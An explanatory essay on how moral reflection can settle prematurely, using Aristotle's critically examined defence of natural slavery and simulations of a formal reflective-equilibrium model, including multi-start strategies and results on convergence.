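# How to keep moral reflection from settling too early

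## What is a premature fixed point in moral reflection?

In moral reflection, people notice that two convictions conflict, test a principle against cases, or listen to an objection, and then keep or change their views. A moral reflection procedure specifies who reflects, on what inputs, by what steps, and when the process ends. A philosopher working alone follows such a procedure, usually without writing it down. An ethics committee also follows one, as does an AI system when a user asks it to weigh arguments and revise its answer.

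Many of these procedures eventually reach a fixed point, which is a state of view that another round of the procedure leaves unchanged. If F is one round of the procedure, a state of view s is a fixed point when F(s) = s. The basin of attraction of a fixed point is the set of starting points from which the procedure ends there. Mathematicians often picture these basins as valleys. A ball released anywhere on the slopes of one valley rolls to the bottom of that valley, even if there is a deeper one over the ridge.

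People usually reflect in order to settle on a view, but whether they settle depends on the procedure F as much as on the merits of the view. A fixed point s is premature if the reflectors would have given it up, by standards they already accept, had they searched more widely or for longer. In other words, there is some wider or longer procedure G that they would accept as an improvement on F, and G would move them off s. A moral realist, who thinks that moral claims are true or false whatever anyone believes, adds that s may simply be false. Most of the difficulty with this idea is in choosing G.

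### Reflective equilibrium, narrow and wide

The best-known procedure of this kind is reflective equilibrium, which Knight, in *Reflective Equilibrium*, describes as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Nelson Goodman proposed it for logic in 1954, as Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) recount in *Reflective equilibrium*. John Rawls named it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and made it a method for ethics. The reflector begins with her initial commitments, the moral judgements she already holds, and looks for general principles that would account for them. Where a principle and a judgement clash, she changes one or the other, and she continues until they fit, a state called reflective equilibrium.

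Rawls admitted only considered judgements, which a person makes when she is reasonably well informed, calm, confident, and without a stake in the answer. Knight points out that these conditions don't limit a judgement's content, so someone can satisfy all of them and be grossly mistaken. Requiring confidence can even do harm. Knight imagines a person with far-right commitments who feels faintly drawn to equality and liberty. Under this requirement, he must set that judgement aside before he starts, although he might have found principled support for it through reflection.

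In narrow reflective equilibrium, the reflector fits principles to her initial judgements and allows only minor changes to those judgements. Richard Brandt's complaint that reflective equilibrium is a "re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices", which Brun and colleagues quote, applies most strongly to this narrow form. In wide reflective equilibrium, the reflector considers the whole range of rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and background theories about subjects such as human psychology and the nature of persons, and she may end up abandoning her initial judgements. Norman Daniels, who did the most after Rawls to develop the wide version, added an independence constraint. A background theory supports a principle only if the theory rests on some judgements other than the ones that already support the principle. Otherwise, the reflector counts one conviction twice.

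Rawls doubted that anyone could survey all the plausible principles and arguments. It follows that every equilibrium anyone has reached is narrower than the ideal, and we can ask whether each would have survived a wider search.

Writers use the term "reflective equilibrium" in two senses. Philosophers mostly mean a temporary state of coherence, which the next good argument may disturb; Rawls called even our firmest convictions "provisional fixed points". Other writers, many of them in online discussions of AI alignment, mean the final state a person would reach after considering every argument. Nobody has shown that such a state exists for any given person, or that there is only one. The temporary sense is the relevant one here, because only an equilibrium that could still change can be premature.

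### Aristotle on natural slavery

In the fourth century BC, Aristotle asked in *Politics* (1999, Benjamin Jowett's translation) whether anyone is a slave by nature, and thought the question easy to answer from both reason and fact. He argued that in everything made of parts, one part rules and another obeys, as soul rules body, intellect rules appetite, humans rule tame animals, and men rule women. He claimed that some people differ from others as body differs from soul. They can follow reasoning but cannot deliberate for themselves, so he concluded that they are natural slaves and better off with a master. Schofield observes in *Ideology and Philosophy in Aristotle's Theory of Slavery* that the book gave a prosperous Athenian a theoretical justification for what he already thought right. Because the theory explained the household, the household looked like another instance of it.

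Aristotle knew of objections to his view that some people are slaves by nature, but he accommodated each one without changing his conclusion. He reports that some people thought slavery existed only by law and was therefore unjust; the orator Alcidamas, whom Schofield quotes, said that nature had made no one a slave. Aristotle replied that the critics were right about slavery by law, since a captive may have been taken in an unjust war, but that this did not refute slavery by nature. He wrote that nature would like to give slaves strong bodies and free men upright ones, but that "the opposite often happens". From this he inferred only that a difference of souls is harder to see than a difference of bodies. He held that slaves have no deliberative faculty, yet he also said that masters should reason with them and not merely give orders. He considered the peoples of Asia intelligent and inventive,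 so he attributed their subjection to a lack of spirit.

Schofield thinks prejudice enters Aristotle's account of slavery when Aristotle stops theorising and takes it for granted that most of the slaves around him, who were foreigners, were slaves by nature. In the theory itself, Aristotle argued from first principles about kinds of rule and treated the question as open, and Schofield concludes, to his own surprise, that the theory is not ideological to any interesting extent. Aristotle often began his ethical writing from reputable opinions and tried to preserve as many of them as he could. Schofield thinks this method offers little resistance to popular prejudice, but he denies that Aristotle used it in the chapters on slavery.

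If Schofield is right, the case is more worrying than simple bias, because someone can know the objections, reason from general premises, and still settle on a bad view. Daniels's independence constraint would have caught part of the problem. The claim that soul rules body does not depend on the judgement that slavery is just, but the claim that men naturally rule women looks much more like another report of Greek custom, so it gives a theory of natural rule less support than it seems to.

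### What a premature fixed point is not

Lock-in is a state in which a conclusion can no longer be changed in practice, whatever people later come to believe. Aristotle's belief in natural slavery was not locked in, because he could have dropped it the following year. Schofield notes that his will freed some of his own slaves. Lock-in can also occur without a premature fixed point. A society might stop believing in natural slavery and still be unable to free anyone because the slaveholders command the army. The two occur together when people act irreversibly on a view that they would later have abandoned.

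Stable disagreement between camps differs from a premature fixed point. Aristotle and Alcidamas might each have reflected at length without changing their views. In computer simulations that Brun and colleagues summarise, repeated runs by one artificial agent fairly often reach the same views, while agents with different initial views seldom converge, so lasting disagreement doesn't prove that anyone stopped early. T. M. Scanlon, whose position Knight sets out, allows that two conflicting equilibria may be equally justified. He advises tracing the two courses of reflection back to where they diverged and asking at each step whether one would still decide the same way. If this leads one side to revise its view by its own standards, that side had stopped too soon, but if neither side changes its view, the disagreement is stable.

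A premature fixed point is hardest to distinguish from a rightly settled conclusion, because the two can feel the same to the person who holds them. Most people who now reflect on slavery reject it and continue to, and their theories and judgements support each other just as Aristotle's did when he defended it. The difference is whether a wider search would change the view, and nobody can tell that from how confident its holder is or how well the theories and judgements fit together.

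Later facts complicate this a little. Brun and colleagues describe Manuel Cordes's example of double jeopardy, a principle in British law that barred courts from re-examining a case. The principle gave way after DNA testing made people think differently about old verdicts. It would be odd to call the earlier view premature, since no search by lawyers at the time would have found a technique that nobody had invented. If "for longer" included waiting for every future discovery, almost any view would count as premature, and the word would no longer be useful.

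### Premature by what standard?

Nobody has an independent way to know the right moral answer. So what could make the view Aristotle settled on premature, besides the fact that later generations settled on other views?

A realist would say that Aristotle's belief in natural slavery was false and that his reflection stopped before he found this out. This fits the way most people talk about the case, and it explains why coherence is not enough. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath, in an objection that Knight discusses, imagine someone whose considered judgement is that killing at random is morally required, and who brings the rest of his views into line with it. For a realist, he is as wrong in equilibrium as he was before. (Defenders of reflective equilibrium compare him to a scientist with an unshakeable belief in creationism, whose bad results do not discredit scientific procedure.) In practice,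 though, the realist reading defines a premature fixed point without giving the reflector any way to detect one, because she can learn the moral facts only through the reflection whose adequacy is in doubt. A false view is also not always a premature one, since a person might search as widely as anyone could and still end with a false view.

An anti-realist, who denies that there are moral facts independent of what people value, has to find the fault within the reflectors' own outlook. On this view, a fixed point is premature if the reflectors would reject it by standards they already accept. This test is often enough. Aristotle appealed to facts, so facts could count against him. Knight reports a study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which professional philosophers' judgements about cases shifted with the order and wording of the cases, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced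 the effect. A philosopher who thinks order is irrelevant has reason, by her own standards, to distrust a conclusion that depends on it.

The anti-realist reading runs into trouble over how much reflection, and what kind, the phrase "would reject" assumes. Its most developed form is idealising subjectivism, the theory that what is valuable for a person is whatever she would value after some ideal process of reflection. That process serves as G. We could look for a specification of it in three places, and each has a problem.

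One might define the process without mentioning the reflector's attitudes. The most promising candidate is full information, which would have corrected Aristotle about the foreigners he had never met. Yet a person who knew every fact would still have to decide how much weight to give an elegant principle against a stubborn intuition, or whether she judges better when calm or when moved. Any answer written into G is a value judgement. Borrowing the standards of physics doesn't help either. If physicists prefer simple theories because simple theories have tended to be true, that gives the anti-realist no reason to prefer simple moral principles, since she thinks there is no independent moral truth for them to match.

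Suppose instead that G is whatever method the reflector now endorses. She may be as divided about methods as she is about morals. Worse, her opinions about method could never be corrected. A man who believes that slaves cannot deliberate, for example, has little reason to treat what they say about slavery as an argument. If G is the method he endorses, it never includes their testimony, and his view counts as fully reflected.

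A natural way to choose a method of moral reflection is to pick the one a person would endorse if she had reflected well, but this is circular. An assembly that cannot agree on a voting rule would face the same problem if told to decide by a vote under the best rule. Requiring that people approve of the process after going through it is far too easy to satisfy, because successful brainwashing also leaves its victims grateful for it. Adding another round of checking to each step gives no reason to stop at that round rather than the next.

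Circularity concerns the choice of process. Even if someone settled that choice, indeterminacy would remain, because the same process may lead to different places depending on the order in which a person meets arguments and experiences. Rawls conceded that the course of reflection itself may affect the principles a person settles on. In one thought experiment, a novel that contains no falsehoods or bad logic reliably turns altruists into egoists. It is unclear whether a wider search includes reading it, because an altruist would call the change a corruption before reading the novel and an insight afterwards. Her altruism is a sound fixed point by her current standards, but a premature one by the standards she would have after reading it.

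These arguments narrow the anti-realist reading but do not refute it. "Premature" can no longer mean "short of the one place where ideal reflection ends", since there may be no such place. Instead, a reflector's view is premature if nearly all the searches she could accept as improvements lead away from it, even if they lead in different directions. She can therefore learn that she stopped too early without learning where she ought to have ended up. If some of these searches lead away from her view and others do not, her values are under-defined at that point, and she has to choose which of her possible later selves to trust, which further information cannot settle.

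This distinction applies to Aristotle's case. His assumption that the slaves of Athens were mostly natural slaves fails on almost any acceptable search. Schofield remarks that a slave owner who took the theory seriously would have had to ask whether his own slave was too shrewd and purposeful to qualify. The theory itself is harder to judge. Commentators have found inconsistencies in it, and *Is Natural Slavery Beneficial?* (Lockwood, 2007) quotes Bernard Williams's verdict that the defence is "a disaster". One apparent inconsistency is that if natural slaves are like children, they would seem to need a parent's kind of rule, which aims at the good of the ruled, but Aristotle gives them a master who uses them for his own ends. Schofield suggests Aristotle could reply that a child, unlike a natural slave, will one day have long-term purposes of its own. If Aristotle had accepted that reply,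 he could have kept the theory and concluded that it applied to very few people, or to none. A realist would say he was still wrong, while an anti-realist might have to say that his own standards allowed him to stop there and that we reject his view by ours.

The lack of an answer key also limits what experiments can show. If a puzzle has a known solution, the experimenter can see that a group has settled too early. On a moral question, she can see only that a wider search changed the group's answer and that its members later endorse the change. The case of the novel shows why this endorsement is weaker evidence than a known solution.

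Five main proposals aim to make a premature fixed point less likely. Reflecting from several starting points can reveal that a conclusion depends on where reflection began. Appointed dissent assigns a person or an AI agent to argue against the favoured view, whether or not they believe the objection. Required diversity brings people with different commitments or methods into the group, so that it does not search only among views that lead to the same conclusion. Delayed commitment puts off acting on a conclusion while the search continues. Its most ambitious version is the "long reflection", in which humanity would postpone its irreversible choices. Scheduled re-examination reopens a settled conclusion at a date, or on a condition, fixed in advance. The problem now arises for AI systems too, because people have begun to ask them for philosophical work. A system that quickly reaches a stable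 answer and repeats it to many users could spread a premature conclusion before anyone has searched further.

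## How does a reflecting mind get stuck?

Prejudice and self-interest may have helped Aristotle to settle where he did. Someone with neither can still get stuck, because in reflective equilibrium her principles and judgements can end up supporting each other so that she revises neither. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) sets out the method as rules that a computer can follow. The simulated reflector is far simpler than a person, but on a small enough topic a researcher can score every view it could hold and check whether it settled on the best one, which nobody can do with real moral reflection.

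### The parts of the model

In the model, a topic is a pool of sentences that includes the negation of each one. Beisbart and colleagues illustrate this with trolley cases, in which someone can save several people from a runaway trolley only if one other person dies. The pool might include the principle that one must always save the largest number of people, the verdict that one may not push a man off a bridge to save five others, and the negations of both.

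Arguments connect the sentences in the pool. Each takes its premises and conclusion from the pool, and the conclusion follows deductively. For example, if sacrificing the one person is impermissible in some trolley cases, and nobody can save everyone in any trolley case, then saving the largest number is not always obligatory. A reflector who accepts both premises and still holds that one must always save the largest number has contradicted herself, perhaps without noticing. The pool and the arguments stay the same throughout.

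The reflector's view has two parts. Her commitments, C, are the sentences she currently accepts, and C0 is the set she starts with. She may have no opinion on some sentences, and her commitments may conflict in hidden ways, but she can't accept both a sentence and its negation. Her theory, T, is a set of sentences from the same pool that serve as her principles. It must be fully consistent, and its content is everything that follows from those principles.

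A single number, Z, measures how good a view is:

Z(C, T | C0) = αA·A(C, T) + αS·S(T) + αF·F(C | C0)

A stands for account, S for systematicity and F for faithfulness. The weights αA, αS and αF add up to one and set how much each quality matters.

Account is the fit between theory and commitments. Beisbart and colleagues give one penalty point for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 of a point for each implication of the theory that the reflector does not accept. They divide the total by the number of sentences in the pool (not counting negations), square the result and subtract the square from one. Because of the squaring, a small misfit lowers the score very little, and each further misfit lowers it more than the one before.

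Systematicity is meant to be high when a theory has few principles and much follows from them. It equals 1 − ((number of principles − 1) / (number of sentences in the theory's content))². A theory with a single principle therefore always gets the maximum score of 1, even if hardly anything follows from it. Later users of the model consider this a flaw.

Faithfulness measures how well the reflector has kept her initial commitments. She loses a point for each one she has dropped or now denies, but none for adding new ones, and the same squaring applies. Beisbart and colleagues mention two reasons for including it: the initial commitments may have some credibility of their own, and a person who abandons too many of them has changed the subject. The model gives no general answer to Brandt's complaint that the method only reshuffles prejudices, because the reflector becomes more conservative as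 αF, the weight on faithfulness, grows.

### From one revision to the next

The reflector begins with her initial commitments and an arbitrary theory. Holding her commitments fixed, she searches every consistent theory and adopts the one that gives the highest Z. She then holds that theory fixed, searches every possible set of commitments, and again adopts the one with the highest Z. If her current choice ties for the highest Z, she keeps it. If only new options tie, she picks one of them at random. She stops when a round of both revisions changes nothing.

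One example in the paper has seven sentences. s1 implies s3, s4, s5 and the negation of s6. s2 implies s5, s6, s7 and the negation of s4, so s1 and s2 cannot both be true. The reflector starts out accepting s3 to s7, with no opinion on s1 or s2. Her weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness. Beisbart and colleagues list her steps, and the values of Z below follow from their formulas.

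She first takes s2 and s3 as her principles, because s2 covers s5, s6 and s7 while s3 covers itself (Z = 0.970). She then brings her commitments into line by accepting s2, rejecting s1, and replacing s4 with its negation (0.987). The fit is now so good that she can simplify her theory by dropping s3 as a principle (0.991). Her theory no longer implies s3, so she gives it up as a commitment too (0.992), and another round changes nothing.

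No other view scores higher, so she has reached a global optimum, but another view scores just as high. At the first step, s1 together with s7 would have scored the same as s2 together with s3, and she chose between them at random, so her values are under-defined here. She also gave up s3 although nothing in her theory contradicted it. It was an isolated conviction that no simple theory explained, and someone who thinks morality contains several unconnected duties might say she should have kept it.

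The process must halt. The reflector moves only when a move raises Z, since the rule for ties keeps her in place otherwise, so she can never return to a view she has left. With seven sentences, each of which she can accept, reject or leave open, there are only 3⁷ = 2,187 possible sets of commitments, so she eventually runs out of moves that raise Z. Her final view scores higher than her first, unless she never moved, but it may not be the highest-scoring view.

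### A small example about promises

A smaller example, invented for this report, makes the trap easier to see. A reflector is thinking about three promises she made. The first was to help with a robbery. The second was to meet a friend for lunch, but on the way she finds an injured stranger who needs a lift to hospital. The third was to a man who lied to get her to make it. Each row of the table is a set of commitments she could hold, each column is a theory, and the numbers are invented values of Z.

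| | Theory 1: promises always bind | Theory 2: promises bind, apart from a list of exceptions | Theory 3: a promise binds if the other person has a fair claim to it and nothing more urgent outweighs that claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1: she may break only the robbery promise | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Row 2: she may break the robbery and lunch promises | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Row 3: she may break all three | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.90 |

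In the full model, each starting point would have its own table, because faithfulness depends on where the reflector began. This simplified version uses the same table for every starting point.

Suppose she revises her theory first. If she starts in row 1 with theory 1, she stays there, because no other theory in that row scores above 0.70, and no other commitments do while she holds theory 1. If she starts in row 2, she picks theory 3 (0.72). Under theory 3, she has a reason to excuse the promise she made to the liar as well, so she moves to row 3 and reaches 0.90. If she starts in row 3, she reaches 0.90 in one step. Row 1 is therefore the basin of attraction of the worse fixed point, and rows 2 and 3 are the basin of the better one.

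The reflector in row 1 hasn't made a mistake at any step. She compared all the theories while holding her commitments fixed, and all the commitments while holding her theory fixed, and each time she correctly concluded that she could not improve. To reach 0.90 she would have to change both together, but her procedure changes only one at a time.

The order of revision matters too. Someone who starts in row 2 with theory 1 ends at 0.90 if she revises her theory first. If she revises her commitments first, she ends at 0.70, because theory 1 fits the commitments of row 1 best. Her convictions, the theories she can choose from and her standard are the same in both cases.

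The reflector can get stuck because of account, the only part of Z that depends on theory and commitments together. Beisbart and colleagues prove that if αA is zero, every fixed point is a global optimum. The reflector then picks the most systematic theory she can find and keeps her initial commitments, whether or not the two agree. She never gets stuck, but the result would not count as reflective equilibrium. Every fixed point is also a global optimum if αA is one, since she can then always make her commitments match her theory exactly. Between these extremes, the mutual support between principles and judgements that makes an equilibrium attractive can also keep her in a poor one.

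### How often simulated reflectors get stuck

Beisbart and colleagues ran early tests on very small problems. With 500 random sets of initial commitments on the seven-sentence structure, 95% of the fixed points were global optima. When they varied the weights at random instead, 88% were.

Freivogel and Cacean (2024, Introduction) tested the model on a much larger scale in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*. They used pools of 12, 14, 16 and 18 sentences, counting negations, so the reflector had to take a view on six to nine questions. For each size, they generated 50 random sets of arguments and 20 random sets of initial commitments. Combining these with 36 settings of the weights and four variants of the model gave 576,000 setups. They have no results for 2,765 of these because they cut off runs that branched too often or went on too long.

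The four variants differ in their penalties and in how widely the reflector searches. Freivogel and Cacean kept the squared penalties in two variants and used linear ones in the other two, since nobody had given a reason for the squaring. In the wide search, as in the original model, the reflector considers every theory, or every set of commitments, at each step. In the local search, she can change her attitude to only one sentence at a time. Freivogel and Cacean compare her possible views to the squares of a chessboard. An ideal reflector would survey the whole board, a wide searcher sees one row or one column at a time, and a local searcher sees only the squares near her own.

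The results are in their chapter *Global Optima and Fixed Points*.

| Search at each step | Penalties | Share of distinct fixed points that were global optima | Share of runs that ended at a global optimum | Share of global optima that some run reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every option | Squared | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| Every option | Linear | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| One sentence | Squared | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
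| One sentence | Linear | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.14 |

The first two columns of results both show how often the process reaches a global optimum, but one counts distinct fixed points and the other counts runs. One setup can produce many runs because ties create branches, and Freivogel and Cacean followed all of them. Suppose ten runs from one setup end at three fixed points, only one of which is a global optimum, and eight of the runs end there. The share is then one in three by fixed points and eight in ten by runs. The choice makes little difference except for local search with linear penalties, where it moves the share from 0.45 to 0.54.

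Even the wide searchers stopped short about a quarter of the time. Freivogel and Cacean say this happens because, as in the promise example, the reflector adjusts theory and commitments alternately and never together. Local searchers stopped short more often, since they can also miss a better theory in their own row. Any view below the best counts as a failure in these figures, whether it is just below or very poor.

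The last column looks worse than it is. In *General Ensemble Properties*, Freivogel and Cacean report that 58% of the setups had more than one global optimum and that the average was about five. A reflector who reaches one of five equally good views has not got stuck, although four of the five may remain unreached. What a low share does mean is that she may never learn that other views would have served her equally well. (Whether reflectors who start from different commitments come to agree is a further matter; Freivogel (2023) found that the model increases agreement without leading everyone to one view.)

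Local search also did worse as the pool grew, while the success rate of wide search stayed about the same. This is worrying because real moral topics involve many more than nine questions, and only local search is feasible on large topics. Freivogel and Cacean mention a reconstruction of Judith Jarvis Thomson's paper "The Trolley Problem" that needs 25 sentences. A wide searcher would have to compare 3²⁵ sets of commitments, or roughly 850 billion, at every revision. However, Freivogel and Cacean warn that their small pools give no solid basis for predictions about large ones.

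The one important exception was that local search with linear penalties found global optima at least as often as wide search when systematicity had more weight than account. So piecemeal reflection is not always worse, and how well it does depends a good deal on what the reflector wants from a theory.

A long history of revisions is poor evidence that someone has searched well. In these simulations, the wide searchers often changed their commitments only once before they settled. The local searchers did worse on average, even though they took many more steps, and more still in larger pools. They needed the extra steps because each one was so short. Once a reflector reaches a fixed point, repeating the same procedure changes nothing, so reflecting for longer can help only if she does something different.

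### Which kind of search is more like ours?

In *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*, Lohse (2023) used the model to ask when citizens with different moral doctrines could all accept the same conception of justice. He chose local search because he wanted reflectors with roughly human abilities. On a topic with 20 sentences, a wide searcher has about 3.5 billion sets of commitments to compare, while a local searcher has about 40. Lohse also argues that the early accounts of reflective equilibrium were meant to describe this piecemeal kind of change.

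Lohse defends the choice with a 2022 study by Sebastian Flick, who found that local search does as well as wide search, but only when every argument has a single premise. Partly for that reason, Lohse built his own simulations from such arguments. Moral arguments usually need more than one premise. Suppose someone accepts neither that fish feel pain nor that it is wrong to cause pain for trivial reasons. Together the two claims would give her a principled view of angling, but neither would alone. If she can add only one claim at a time, the first brings no benefit, so her procedure rules it out.

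Freivogel and Cacean think local search may miss changes of this kind. In their data, local search seemed to do worse as arguments had more premises, though the results were too erratic for them to be confident. The obvious remedy is to let the reflector change several sentences at once, and the tutorial *Introduction of using the package rethon* shows how to do this in the model's software. But the number of candidates she has to compare then rises quickly. On a topic with nine sentences, a reflector who may change one of them has 19 candidates, counting her present view. If she may change up to two she has 163, with up to three she has 835, and with no limit she has 19,683.

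In their *Summary*, Freivogel and Cacean suggest two less demanding strategies that they had not tested, random walks and backtracking. On a random walk, the reflector sometimes takes a step whether or not it improves her view. When she backtracks, she returns to an earlier choice and tries another branch.

The promise example shows why either might work. The reflector stuck at 0.70 needs only one step that her rule forbids. If she excuses the missed lunch while she still believes that promises always bind, her score falls to 0.60, but on her next revision she switches to theory 3 and from there reaches 0.90. She could also go back to her choice of theory and try one that came second or third. Both of the rejected theories lead to 0.90 within a round or two, although both look worse than theory 1 when she picks them up. Backtracking among ties alone would not help her, because she never faced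 a tie. (Simulated annealing, a method from engineering, makes such losses common early in a search and rare later on.)

Being willing to accept losses is risky, because most steps that make a view worse don't lead to a better one. In the model this risk is small, because the reflector can record her best-scoring view so far and return to it if she finds nothing better. A person has no such score to consult. If she tries out a theory that seems worse and comes to like it, she has to judge whether she has found a better view or only got used to a different one.

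### What the model leaves out

The model may make reflection look easier than it is, because it leaves out many of the things that stop people from reflecting. The reflector feels no disgust, shame or sympathy, and she has no friends or employer who would mind if she changed her view. Lohse left out the political culture in which citizens form their beliefs because he wanted to know which beliefs they could justify, not how they came to hold them. A group can also get stuck in ways that a lone reflector cannot, since its members react to one another.

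The model may also make getting unstuck look harder than it is. Freivogel (2023), in *Virtuously Circular*, notes that the framework has no place for inductive, abductive or probabilistic reasoning. The simulated reflector treats all her commitments as equally firm, whereas a person can hold one loosely and give it up easily. The shares in the table are averages over random arguments, random convictions and a wide range of weights. They therefore can't be read as the chance that a particular person's moral view is premature, and Freivogel and Cacean themselves refuse to draw general conclusions from them about how well the variants perform.

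The mechanism carries over to moral questions, since it needs only a reflector who judges her principles and convictions by each other and refuses any step that makes the fit worse. The model also makes the anti-realist's definition of a premature fixed point precise. A reflector who accepts Z as her standard and stops below the global optimum would give up her view by that standard if someone showed her the better one. But this requires her to accept the weights. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method should fix them, whether they depend on the topic, or whether each reflector may choose them. Since different weights can make different views the best, she could nominally escape a trap just by changing them.

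For a realist, Z doesn't measure whether a moral theory is correct. Suppose a man's initial commitments consist of one principle and everything that follows from it, and he adopts that principle as his theory. Account, systematicity and faithfulness all equal 1, so Z also equals 1, its maximum, whatever the weights. The principle could be the one in Kelly and McGrath's objection, that killing at random is morally required. By the model's measure, he isn't stuck and has no reason to change his view.

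A global optimum can be premature even for someone who accepts Z, because it is only the best view she can build from the sentences in the pool. The pool never changes, so she cannot learn of an argument that nobody had thought of when she started, or of a case that none of her sentences describes. Beisbart and colleagues show how to build background theories into the arguments, which brings the model closer to wide reflective equilibrium, but those theories are also fixed in advance. A slave owner whose pool leaves out the testimony of slaves could search every combination of his sentences without considering that testimony.

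## Does reflecting from several starting points help?

The reflector in the promise example got stuck because she began in row 1, and nothing she could see from there would have warned her. If she had run the procedure again from row 2 or row 3, she would have reached the better view and could have compared the two. Engineers call this multi-start search, which means running the whole procedure several times, changing something at the start of each run, and comparing the endpoints.

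A person reflecting on a moral question can start from different initial commitments, consider a different theory first, or take the same cases in another order or wording. She can also give the question to someone else who follows the same method. Catherine Elgin, whom Knight quotes, gives a reason to do this when she says that what we accept is "vulnerable to vagaries of history and personality". If a conclusion appears only when reflection starts from one upbringing, or from one ordering of the cases, then it depends partly on that accident.

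### How many starts are enough?

Suppose a share p of the possible starts leads to the best endpoint, and the reflector picks n starts independently. The probability that all of them miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. In the promise example, when she revises her theory first, two of the three rows lead to the best view, so p = 2/3. One random start misses a third of the time, and three starts all miss with probability (1/3)³ = 1/27, or just under 4%. If only one start in ten leads to the best endpoint, it takes 29 starts to have a 95% chance of reaching it. If one in a hundred does, it takes 299. A person could hardly reflect on euthanasia from scratch 29 times, but a computer program might be able to.

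She also has to recognise the best endpoint when she reaches it. In the model, she can pick the one with the highest Z. She should not pick an endpoint just because it is the most common. If nine starts in ten lead to the same poor view, five runs will all end there 59% of the time, and their agreement shows only that many starting points lead to that view.

The formula also holds only if the starts do not share a flaw. Suppose there is a 30% chance that one of the reflector's assumptions keeps all her starts from reaching the best view, and that otherwise each start succeeds with probability 2/3. Three starts then all miss with probability 0.3 + 0.7/27, or about 33%, and adding more starts cannot bring that below 30%. For example, a slave owner who ignores the testimony of slaves could reflect three times, starting once from household management, once from the laws of war and once from the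 nature of the soul, and that testimony would be missing each time.

The 75% success rate of Freivogel and Cacean's wide searchers is an average over many different problems, and using it as p overstates the benefit of extra starts whenever p varies between problems. If p were 0.75 in every problem, three starts would all miss only once in 64 tries. But the average would also be 75% if every start succeeded in three-quarters of the problems and no start succeeded in the rest. Three starts would then all miss a quarter of the time, as often as one start would. Someone with a single moral question does not know which kind of problem she has.

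### A new start can move the target

In moral reflection, how good a view looks may depend on where the reflector started, because faithfulness measures the view against her own initial commitments. If she changes those commitments, she also changes the standard by which she judges the result. This differs from an engineering problem, where the quality of a given solution does not depend on where the search began.

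Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates this with four sentences. One is the principle that a person must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone. It implies the other three, which are that a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, that a bystander must not push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley, and that a bystander must not divert the trolley towards one workman to save five. Most people accept the first two verdicts and reject the third. With weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, a reflector who starts with these views adopts the principle and changes her mind about diverting the trolley.

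Two imaginary reflectors, Ann and Ben, each start with a single conviction. Ann's is the judgement that the bystander may divert the trolley, and Ben's is the principle. They compare a strict view, made up of the principle and everything that follows from it, with a permissive view, on which the bystander may divert the trolley and the principle is therefore false. Each view fits its own theory perfectly, and each theory has only one principle, so account and systematicity equal 1 for both. By the model's formulas, Ben's Z is 1 for the strict view and 0.994 for the permissive one, and Ann's scores are the reverse. Each has reached a global optimum, so neither has a reason to move.

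A reflector who wants to compare her runs fairly can score every endpoint against the commitments she really began with, using each new start only as a place to search from. The promise table scores endpoints this way. The drawback is that her original prejudices still count in the scoring. She could instead leave faithfulness to those commitments out of the comparison, but then any tidy theory that fits its own verdicts scores equally well, however repellent it is.

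### Monstrous starting points

Kelly and McGrath object to reflective equilibrium with the example of a man who thinks that killing at random is morally required. As Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022) report in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*, Kelly and McGrath argue that a person who begins with baseless beliefs about fruit flies will lose them if he applies the best scientific methods correctly, but that reflective equilibrium gives no such guarantee. They would therefore admit only starting judgements that already have some rational standing. Much of the justification then comes from whatever gives the judgements that standing, and the search for equilibrium matters less.

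Rechnitzer and Schmidt deny that the mere possibility of such a case discredits the method. Some principles of modern physics also look absurd at first, and if the judgement about killing did survive a wide search, we would by then be able to explain why it wrongly seemed absurd. They also think it is very unlikely to survive. The man would have to answer arguments from human rights and the Golden Rule, whose premises most people hold firmly, and it is hard to think of even one argument for his judgement that has credible premises. He could protect his judgement with ad hoc changes, but these would make his overall position less plausible.

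Reflecting from several starting points works well when a man has one monstrous judgement among many ordinary ones. It works less well when he judges, in one crowded place after another, that he must kill a few people there, and he has never cared about human rights. Rechnitzer and Schmidt admit that they rely on assumptions about what people actually believe, and that if the judgement survived an adequately wide search, it would be reasonable for that man to hold it, though other people could reach their own equilibrium and act on that. A realist will think they concede too much. An anti-realist can accept the concession, but must then say that several starting points protect people against accidents in their own reflection and do not protect anyone against a thoroughly bad character.

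The objection also affects which starting points to choose. A reflector gains little by starting from the view that random killing is permissible if she already has overwhelming reasons against it. She gains more by starting from views that she might easily have held or that people she respects hold. Rechnitzer and Schmidt would also include judgements that Rawls's conditions may exclude, such as "I am being treated unfairly here" from someone who faces discrimination and so has a stake in the answer. They grant that filtering out obvious sources of error can save time. Someone who reflects more than once can use the filter in one run and leave it out of another.

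### Where simulated reflectors end up

Freivogel used the formal model to test how often different starting points lead to the same result. He generated 13,000 random sets of arguments about seven sentences and gave each set two starting points, which were random sets of initial commitments. He counted only what he calls full equilibria, in which the view is a global optimum and the theory implies all of the reflector's commitments and nothing else. About half of the 26,000 starting points led to at least one full equilibrium. In 2,444 pairs, each starting point led to exactly one, and the two matched in 648 of those pairs (27%).

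Two people can disagree less without agreeing completely, so Freivogel also checked whether they could pool their commitments without contradiction. The share of pairs that could do so rose from 7% before reflection to 31% after it. Some of this rise comes from each person's own commitments becoming consistent rather than from people moving closer together. A random set of initial commitments may contradict itself, which makes it incompatible with every other set, whereas a full equilibrium is always consistent. Reflection also made some pairs incompatible, including 17% of those that were compatible at the start.

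The weights made a considerable difference, as Freivogel's further runs show.

| Weights (account, systematicity, faithfulness) | Pairs that reached the same view | Compatible before | Compatible after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 34% | 18% | 57% |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 31% | 5% | 31% |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 27% | 7% | 31% |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 24% | 13% | 30% |
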